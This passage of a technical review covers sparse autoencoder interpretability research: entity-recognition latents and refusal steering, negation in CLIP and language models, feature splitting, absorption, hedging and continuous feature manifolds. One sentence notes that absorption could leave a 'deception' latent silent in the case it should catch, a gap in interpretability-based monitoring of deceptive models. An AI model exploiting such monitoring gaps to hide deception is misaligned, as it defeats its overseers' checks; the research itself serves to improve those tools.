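The table shows the typical pattern, but both latents make some errors. An inactive known-entity latent could mean that the model does not recognise a name or that there is no name. An active unknown-entity latent supports the first reading, because it rarely fires on ordinary words. Together, the two latents distinguish an unrecognised name (the phonologists' minus) from the absence of a name (their blank), which a single latent would merge.

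Ferrando and colleagues then changed these latents' contributions in the chat version of the model. Boosting the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to that direction. Boosting the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The boosts were about twice as large as the activation vector, so the results are clearer evidence of what the directions can do than of how much they matter at normal strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

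In Claude, the signal for missing knowledge seems to be on by default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to speculate unless something inhibits this default. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active when a user asks a question, and recognising the entity suppresses them. This matches the version of the construction in which the positive input is always present. If a "can't answer" latent is silent on a question about Michael Jordan, it has been actively suppressed, which allows the model to answer.

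The default "I don't know" features can also turn back on when the model knows the answer. In a preliminary note, Anthropic describes telling Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without this instruction. Features for playing a child had boosted the default features. Labeling the "I don't know" features as "the model lacks this knowledge" would therefore be too strong.

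### Whether "not X" has its own direction

Writers can also state an absence outright, as in "a dog that is not on the grass". A network could represent this with a general direction for "not", with a separate representation for "not on the grass", or by weakening its representation of grass.

There is good evidence for a general direction. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) studies CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space and matches them by similarity. A language model wrote a negated version of each of 4,000 captions. In three CLIP models, a linear classifier could tell the negated captions from the originals with at least 99% accuracy by the fourth layer of the text encoder. A classifier can do this by detecting words like "no" and "without", so the accuracy alone does not show that CLIP represents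 what is absent.

A direction for "not" also has little effect on CLIP's matching unless someone amplifies it. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" for many objects. The differences were fairly consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. But for the query "no X", an image without the object outscored an image with it only 11.2% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The rankings for "a X" and "no X" were almost the same.

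To find out why, they split the vector for a negated query into a part along the vector for the object and a remainder. The remainder alone would have ranked a pair of images correctly 68% of the time, but the part for the object was much stronger and favoured images that contained the object. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy from 12% to about 66%. For queries of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder alone was right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it could not help.

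Sammani and colleagues had more success by pushing CLIP's text activations towards their negation direction. On 900 simple queries, the share of top-ranked images that a judging model accepted rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A CLIP model retrained on 12 million negated examples reached 53.1%, but scored slightly higher than the steered model when smaller models judged the results.

Alshehri and colleagues got a better result by leaving "not" out of the query. They scored each image for the object and subtracted the score from one, which ranked 88.7% of pairs correctly. This amounts to a closed-world reading, because it treats weak evidence of presence as evidence of absence. It works here because CLIP detects these objects well.

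*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two explanations of how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B process prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model might suppress words related to amphibians, or it might construct a representation of the alternatives, such as mammals.

Zhou and colleagues found that early layers move information about "not" to the word it applies to, where a linear method can read it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention modules in the middle layers then pass on a result that depends on both words. To interpret that result, they checked which vocabulary words it made more or less likely. For "not gas", it promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia", it promoted "America". It promoted words related to "not Y" in over 80% of examples and suppressed words related to Y in over 30%. The criterion was lenient, because one related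 word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

This suggests that the model itself often infers "something else" from "not this", using the category in the prompt to narrow the options. An SAE may then show the alternative instead of the absence. In Llama, a prompt about operating systems that are not open source activated a latent that promotes "Windows" and ".exe". A reader would see a latent for Windows, with no reference to open source in its label. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 latents for each of 20 prompts and found interpretable latents like this one, which promoted the answer, for only eight.

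The model may also compute the right information without that information determining its answer. On 648 negated prompts, six models preferred the correct answer only 45% to 58% of the time. Yet adding the negation shifted the odds in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. Later attention modules promoted familiar associations, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%.

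### Testing by adding the concept

A unit may never fire where a concept is present because the two are unrelated. For example, a unit for dog snouts does not fire on volcanoes, but adding a volcano to the background of a dog photograph may not change its activation. To show that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, a researcher has to add the concept to an input that activates the unit and see whether the activation falls.

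Hesse and colleagues used this test to check a method that Mu and Andreas published in 2020. The method describes a unit with a logical expression, such as "A and not B", chosen to match the image regions where the unit fires. The "not" only means that the unit and the concept rarely occur in the same place. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the concept after "not", the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units. In ResNet-50 it was 0.15 for both. The excluded concepts therefore did not suppress the units.

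The same test works for an SAE latent on text if the starting passage activates the latent, since an activation of zero cannot fall further. A researcher can also compare pre-activations, which can fall below zero. Either way, the test needs a control in which the researcher adds unrelated words. In Bolik and colleagues' experiment, even compatible adjectives stopped many latents from activating, so a latent that stops activating after an addition may have stopped because the wording changed. The drop has to be clearly larger than the drop unrelated words cause.

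Even a clear drop could come from interference, as it did in the dog dispute. Researchers need a second experiment to find out whether the network uses the absence. They leave the concept in place, restore the latent to its earlier value, and check whether the output changes.

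## Feature splitting and absorption

A narrower latent can fire where a reader expects a broad one to. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains and fires on most instances of its concept, but it does not fire wherever a particular narrower latent does.

### "Math" in three dictionaries

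Bricken and colleagues found that small dictionaries had latents for mathematical text in general, while larger ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics. The table shows a simplified version of this with three made-up dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Latents for mathematics | Active on "the angles of a triangle" | Active on "solve for x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | math | math | math |
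| medium | algebra, geometry | geometry | algebra |
| large | equations, matrices, triangles, circles | triangles | equations |

In the medium dictionary, the "algebra" latent is correctly inactive on the phrase about triangles, but this isn't evidence that the phrase isn't mathematical. To detect mathematics, a reader has to check the whole group of latents and count the concept as present if any of them fires. Concluding that mathematics is absent requires every latent in the group to be inactive and the group to cover the whole subject, since a sentence about probability would leave both "algebra" and "geometry" at zero.

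Real splits can be just as orderly. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, give way to three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had two latents for tokens that begin with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the single most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. (A dictionary can also split a concept because the concept varies continuously, which the next section covers.)

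### Whether any dictionary size gives the right units

Even if dictionaries keep splitting concepts as they grow, the latents might match the network's own features at one particular size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set whose members do not break down into smaller parts.

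"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes an experiment that inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. An inserted latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had decoder directions unlike any in the smallest, and latents of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction.

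One of the new latents fires on "make sure". On text where it fires, reconstruction error is higher than on other text, by 22% for the smallest SAE and by 13% for the SAE that has the latent. The smallest SAE has no latent whose inactivity could indicate that "make sure" is absent.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A dictionary with such a latent can represent a mention of Einstein while its latents for "scientist" and "German", if it has them, are inactive.

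The same thing can happen to unrelated properties. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. In a dictionary with six latents, one for each property, a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". In a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, which has no latent for "blue" alone.

The decomposition into parts is informative but incomplete. Given a set of parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, but the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied two models and no very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether another method could find such units.

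### Why training silences a broad latent

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty whenever one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Let the perpendicular unit vectors p and c be the directions of the parent feature ("animal") and the child feature ("dog"). The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation vector is either p or p + c.

The obvious dictionary has a latent for each direction. Both latents fire at 1 on p + c, so their activations add up to 2. But a single latent with decoder direction (p + c)/√2 can reconstruct the same vector by firing at √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the single latent.

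| Input | Separate latents | Total activation | With absorption | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | parent 1, child 0 | 1 | parent 1, child 0 | 1 |
| p + c | parent 1, child 1 | 2 | parent 0, child √2 | 1.41 |

The code with absorption requires the parent latent's encoder row to be p − c, which gives 1 on the input p and 0 on p + c. The parent latent now detects "A and not B", where B is an instance of A. Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so inspecting the decoder would not reveal the problem.

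If the child is present on a fraction q of tokens, absorption lowers the average loss by λ(2 − √2)q, or about 0.59λq. If the penalty instead adds λ for each active latent, as in JumpReLU SAEs, the reduction is λq. TopK SAEs have no penalty term, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which improves the reconstruction.

Gradual training can reach this code because every step towards it pays. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full, with p − δc as the parent's encoder row and c + δp, scaled to length one, as the child's decoder direction. The total activation on p + c is then

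(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to √2 while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which decoder directions can have any length, so that the total falls from 2 to 1. The proof compares codes within this one family and does not establish that full absorption is the best code of all.

The same gain in sparsity can also cause splitting. If narrow latents cover every instance of "math", and each has some of the "math" direction in its decoder, the broad latent is no longer needed and can disappear. If they cover only some instances, the broad latent remains but does not activate on those instances.

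### What a trained SAE learns

Chanin and colleagues checked that training finds this solution. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents, trained on 100 million of these activations, recovered all four perfectly.

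They then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only together with the common one (the parent), while keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. The encoder for the parent's latent learned to turn that latent off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned a decoder direction that combined both features. The latents for the two independent features did not change. Since the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the parent's latent failed to activate on a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent.

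Absorption can be partial when the parent's strength varies or the hierarchy isn't strict. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent fired weakly on some inputs that contained the child. Its activation was 0.22 at a parent strength of 1.0, 0.12 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75. The child's latent supplies a fixed amount of the parent direction, and the parent's latent adds the remainder only when that amount is too small. In a further test, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 for the parent alone.

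### "Starts with S", except for "short"

To show absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose presence is beyond dispute, so they used the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied directly to the activation vector.

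The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. None of the SAEs matched the probes. The letter latents were precise but missed many words in dictionaries with few active latents per token. When more latents were active, the letter latents missed fewer words but also fired on words with other first letters.

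In some of the misses, another latent fires in place of the expected one. For example, in a layer 3 dictionary with 59 active latents per token, the latent for tokens that start with S has an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can output its first letter. The latent that fires there responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent would have.

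To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated the active latents one at a time, setting each to zero, and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. They then removed the probe direction from the "short" latent's contribution and repeated the test. Ablating what remained had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the part of the latent that encodes the first letter.

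The gaps left by splitting are easy to predict from a latent's label, but those left by absorption are not. Anyone who knows that a latent is for capital L will expect it not to fire on "lion", but they would have no reason to expect a "starts with S" latent to miss "short" when it fires on most other S words. These exceptions depend on which narrow latents a dictionary contains, so two dictionaries for the same layer can have different ones. The usual label tests are unlikely to expose them, since the latent does fire on most S words. This matters most for latents that people might use as alarms, because a "deception" latent with one unexpected gap could fail to fire in the very case it was meant to detect.

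### How researchers measure absorption

The case of "short" became the template for a metric:

1. Find the main latents for a letter, including more than one if the letter has split.
2. Collect the words on which all of them are silent but the probe correctly detects the letter.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score of the right letter.
4. Count an absorption if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

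The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words for which the probe correctly detects the letter. It was above zero in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider dictionaries and sparser ones had higher rates, while the layer made no obvious difference.

Jakub Dvořák's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026) reports an absorption rate of 12.7% with 22 active latents per token and 1.0% with 445, in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 latents at layer 12. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with size in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, where the change was small.

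The original metric is conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, or where the main latent activates weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will write the answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

For these reasons, Karvonen and colleagues changed the measurement. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, SAEBench replaces ablation with each latent's contribution to the probe direction. If x is the activation vector, zᵢ the activation of latent i, dᵢ its decoder direction and p now the probe direction, the latent's share is

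zᵢ(dᵢ·p) / (x·p)

Suppose x·p is 10, the S latent does not activate, and the "short" latent contributes 6, or 60%. For full absorption, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires every main latent to be effectively zero and the largest contributor to supply at least 40%, so this case counts. It would not count if the S latent activated weakly and contributed 3. A second score, fractional absorption, covers such cases by measuring how much the other latents contribute when the main ones fall short.

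### Where the two metrics disagree

The projection metric, as Dvořák calls the SAEBench version, detects whether a latent carries some of the probe direction but does not test whether the model uses it. For spelling, the case of "short" suggests that the two occur together. But when Dvořák tried both metrics on whether a token begins with a capital letter, they disagreed.

The projection metric found a single dominant latent in place of the main ones for 12% of the candidate words, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation metric found no absorption in 727 candidates for Gemma 2 2B and 273 for Gemma 2 9B. A weak model or a broken metric doesn't explain the lack of absorption under the ablation metric. Gemma 2 9B did the task with 91% accuracy, and at the same layer the ablation metric detected absorption for spelling. Dvořák also made the spelling task harder until accuracy fell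 to about 90%, and absorption was still above zero.

Dvořák argues that the projection metric over-reports on properties like capitalisation. Capitalisation is common and correlated with many other things, so a dictionary may spread it over several latents. One of these latents will sometimes have the largest projection even though the model doesn't rely on it as a substitute.

The evidence for this is thin, as Dvořák acknowledges, because it rests on one well-tested property and one family of models. The 12% comes from 130 words, and its 95% confidence interval, from 8% to 19%, slightly overlaps the interval for random directions. Another weakness is that the ablation metric depends on how well the model performs. As spelling accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the absorption rate by this metric rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection metric stayed at around 60% of candidates.

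The disagreement matters less than it might seem for interpreting a zero activation. In the original procedure, the candidates are all words on which the main latents do not activate although a probe detects the property. An absorption rate of zero means that no single latent represented the property in their place on those words. It does not make zero activation in the main latents better evidence that the property is absent.

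The choice of metric affects how far the published absorption rates can be trusted, and most of those rates concern spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a design that learns a hierarchy of latents, still measures absorption on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also tests families of concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, leaves out the absorption metric because that metric diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

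### Finding absorption without labels

Both metrics need a probe, which requires labelled examples. These are easy to get for first letters but hard to get for most concepts people would want to monitor. The derivation suggests a sign of absorption that needs no labels. Under full absorption, the parent latent's encoder points along p − c and its decoder along p, so the cosine similarity between them is only 0.71. Chanin and colleagues propose looking for this asymmetry but caution that it can have other causes.

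Interference can also make a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. The encoder row (1, 0.75), which removed the effect of law in the dog dispute, has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the decoder direction (1, 0), even though that example involved no absorption. Forcing the encoder and decoder to be identical would prevent this asymmetry, but the encoder could then no longer compensate for interference in this way.

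Another idea is to search for two latents that have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token, as "starts with S" and "short" would. Latents for the words "Barack" and "Obama" would pass this test too. In a trial on Gemma 2 2B, the search returned many pairs that were unrelated or that did fire together on the right prompt, and its score did not track absorption.

Meta-SAEs offer a more direct clue. If the "Einstein" latent contains a part for words that begin with E, that is a reason to check whether the "starts with E" latent is silent on Einstein's name. For a particular silent latent, a reader can similarly measure how much of its decoder direction the active latents together contribute. A large amount suggests absorption, though Dvořák's result shows that some overlap arises by chance. An ablation can then test whether the model uses this overlap.

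### Matryoshka SAEs

The most successful remedy so far changes how the dictionary is trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at all five sizes.

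In the parent and child example, suppose now that the parent latent is in the innermost dictionary and the child latent is outside it. On the input p + c, the inner dictionary cannot use the child latent. If the parent latent fires at 1, the inner reconstruction misses only c, and the squared error is 1. If the parent latent does not fire, the reconstruction misses both directions, and the squared error is 2. Not firing now raises the reconstruction error by more than it lowers the sparsity penalty, unless the penalty is very high. Since the parent latent already supplies p, the child latent can specialise in c.

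Bussmann and colleagues tracked one latent across dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents, it fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for both names, but its latent for female names still fired on them.

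On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The 0.49 rate is far above the rates in Dvořák's replication, which used a smaller dictionary from a different training method, so absorption rates are best compared within one experiment.

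Some absorption remains at a rate of 0.05, and the method protects a broad latent only from narrower latents outside its own group. If a rare parent and its even rarer child are both among the last 35,000 latents, no smaller dictionary has to represent the parent without the child, so the incentive for absorption returns. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that different training runs are not guaranteed to produce the same latents. Absorption is only one reason a latent may be silent, and adding adjectives silenced many latents in Bolik and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs too.

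### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries distort latents in another way. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. When a dictionary is too small to give two correlated features a latent each, the latent for one feature also includes some of the other.

One of their examples has a single latent for a parent feature p and a child feature c. The input is p with probability 0.3, p + c with probability 0.1, and otherwise zero. The encoder and decoder share a unit-length direction. If that direction is exactly p, the latent reconstructs the parent perfectly but always misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction is about 0.96p + 0.29c, which reduces the error to 0.07. The latent then partly reconstructs the child, but represents the parent slightly wrongly on every input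 that contains it.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here because the child never appears without the parent, so mixing the child's direction into the latent never makes the latent fire more often. If the features are only correlated, the mixture can make the latent fire when the child appears alone, and a strong enough penalty can remove it.

Hedging affects zeros more directly when two features tend not to occur together, because the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. Suppose a latent for p has the direction 0.96p − 0.29c, and the input contains 0.2 of p and 1 of c. The pre-activation is about −0.10, so the latent outputs zero even though p is present. The penalty does not discourage this either, since a negative component never makes the latent fire more.

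To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. Old latents that had been carrying parts of the newly represented features should then lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. In one trial with a single added latent, the new latent fired on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

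In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below than in larger dictionaries, but it did not reach zero at any size. The measurement used only decoder directions to separate hedging from absorption, which changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | reconstruction error |
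| Gets worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |
| Relation between the features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Effect on the latent | encoder and decoder differ | both change in the same way |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues made the two effects cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary produced almost perfect latents.

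On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE beat both the standard and the Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks while keeping absorption low, although higher weights did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, which they could not explain. One weight per dictionary cannot cancel the errors for every parent-child pair at once, because the right balance can differ between pairs. They suggest a separate weight for each latent might do better, but have not tried it.

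## Continuous concepts and on-off features

Dictionaries also split concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, hue or time of day. Latents for these concepts divide a range of values, much as the mathematics latents in the last section divided a subject into topics. Each latent is therefore inactive over most of the range, even when the concept is present.

### Intensity and value

A concept can be continuous in two ways. It can be present more or less strongly, as anger is in a letter of complaint. That scale starts at zero, which means no anger. A concept can also be a variable that takes one of many values. Tuesday is not a larger amount of "day" than Monday, and 0 °C is not the absence of a temperature. A contract that never mentions the weather has no temperature, which is different from having a low one.

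In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah represents the two kinds of continuity, intensity and value, separately in the geometry. Olah keeps the parts of the linear representation hypothesis that say feature vectors add up and intensity sets their length, but drops the requirement that each feature have a single direction. Each point on a feature's manifold has its own ray from the zero point. Moving outwards along a ray raises the intensity, and moving from one ray to another changes the value. As the intensity falls to zero, the manifold shrinks to a single point.

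A feature with only one ray needs only one latent, whose activation measures intensity. For a variable with many values, a single latent's reading mixes intensity and value. Suppose the variable lies in a plane with strength r and angle θ, and a latent's encoder direction is a unit vector at angle φ. Before the bias, the latent's pre-activation is

r cos(θ − φ)

A result of 0.5 could mean that the variable has exactly the latent's value at half strength, or that it is at full strength but 60° away from that value. Recording only whether the latent fired discards even this ambiguous number.

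### Eight latents on a circle

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has eight latents whose directions are 45° apart. Each latent fires when its dot product with the input exceeds 0.9. On the circle, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the input and the latent's direction, so each latent fires on inputs within about 26° of its direction. The table shows how the 135° latent responds.

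| Input | Active latents | State of the 135° latent |
|---|---|---|
| value 100°, strength 1 | 90° | silent, because the variable has another value |
| value 112.5°, strength 1 | 90° and 135° | active |
| variable not present | none | silent, because there is no value |
| value 135°, strength 0.5 | none | silent, because the right value is too faint |
| value 100°, strength 2 | 45°, 90° and 135° | active, although the value is 35° away |

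The 135° latent is zero in both the first and third rows, so only the other latents in the group can distinguish the two cases. If the 90° latent is active, the variable has a value that is not close to 135°. If all eight latents are inactive, the variable is probably absent, though the fourth row shows that it may only be weak. The group therefore provides the domain check that an "organism" latent provided for "animals".

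An inactive latent does not imply the opposite value in any of these cases. The value opposite 135° is 315°, and a variable at 100° is far from it. If a text names one day of the week and the "Tuesday" latent is correctly inactive, the day could be any of the other six.

Even with the whole group, a reader who records only which latents are on or off gets a coarse value. When the 90° latent fires alone at strength 1, the value could be anywhere from 71° to 109°. The latent's dot product of 0.98 narrows this to two candidates, 80° and 100°. The silent 135° latent's pre-activation distinguishes them, because its dot product is 0.82 at 100° and only 0.57 at 80°. A reader can also use the two dot products to solve for strength and angle together.

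### Weekdays and temperatures in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for variables like this in trained models. They first had to define a multi-dimensional feature, since any two features together occupy two dimensions. They called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as might be possible for latitude and longitude. A feature is also reducible if it splits into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. All other features are irreducible. Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so they measured how close each candidate came.

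To find candidates, they grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. The weekday group ranked ninth of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles mostly appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked intensity and set the circle's radius. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, which fits Olah's picture of rays.

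Two of the models Engels and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use these circles for arithmetic with days and months. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. On the equivalent task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. Engels and colleagues then moved the point on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circle for weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly.

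Olah proposed testing whether a model represents the days of the week continuously by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. In ordinary prompts, the seven days form separate clusters with nothing between them. When Engels and colleagues wrote "very early on" or "very late on" before a day, Mistral's activation shifted towards the previous or the next day, respectively. This shows that the model can represent values between the clusters, but because the test involved no intervention, it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

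Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested intermediate values by steering Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 19, they found roughly line-shaped sets of activations for temperature and age, a circle for days, a helix for years, and a bowl-like surface for colours, with hue running around it. For temperature, they used the prompt "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is" and averaged the activations within successive bands of temperature. They then moved the activation in small steps from each average to the next and recorded the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". These probabilities changed smoothly, as did those for the other variables they steered. A value between two averages therefore has its own effect, which an on-off description of the layer would omit.

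### Why training tiles a circle

The sparsity penalty rewards a dictionary for dividing a circle into many short arcs, much as it rewards absorption. Take four latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. To rebuild a point at 45° on a circle of radius 1, two of them must fire at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. A latent at 45° could do it alone with an activation of 1. With n evenly spaced latents, the average total activation for a perfect reconstruction is

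(n/π) tan(π/n)

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Extra latents keep reducing the penalty, but by less and less.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this tiling when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Larger dictionaries covered the circle with shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Other toy manifolds could take many thousands of latents before the loss levelled off.

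A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so using several to tile a continuous variable can leave rare concepts without one. If every feature were either fully present or absent, one latent could reconstruct each feature and a second would add nothing, so a dictionary of N latents would learn the N most common features. When the data contain a manifold, adding another latent to tile a common variable may lower the loss by more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

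Michaud and colleagues simulated how features compete for a dictionary's latents. They made the most common feature a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it received more latents, and they made all the other features discrete. A simulated dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because nearly all the rest of its latents went to the manifold. Such a dictionary would have no latent for millions of rare features.

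They could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way, since nobody knows how common each feature is or what shape the manifolds have. Reassuringly, they found that the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2. The eight-latent example suggests that this is because, with a fixed threshold, the arc a latent covers depends on strength. At strength 2 each latent covered a much wider arc, and at 0.5 it covered nothing. The weekday features in GPT-2 vary in strength, so the worst case may be uncommon for features like these.

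### Capture, shattering and dilution

A zero means something different depending on how the dictionary represents the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways, which are capture and two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution. In capture, the same few latents fire on every value, and their proportions encode the value. The number of latents needed is about the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and the latents rarely fire together. In dilution, several redundant latents fire at each value, and the set changes gradually along the manifold.

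| Arrangement | Latents active at one value | What one silent latent suggests |
|---|---|---|
| capture | the same small set at every value | the concept is absent |
| shattering | one or very few | another value, or no value |
| dilution | several from a large, overlapping group | little without the rest of the group |

To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with four manifolds present in each input. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number that could be active. Capture was best when about four latents were active. The dictionaries shattered the manifolds when fewer were active and diluted them when many more were. Changing only the sparsity setting can therefore move the same variable from capture to dilution.

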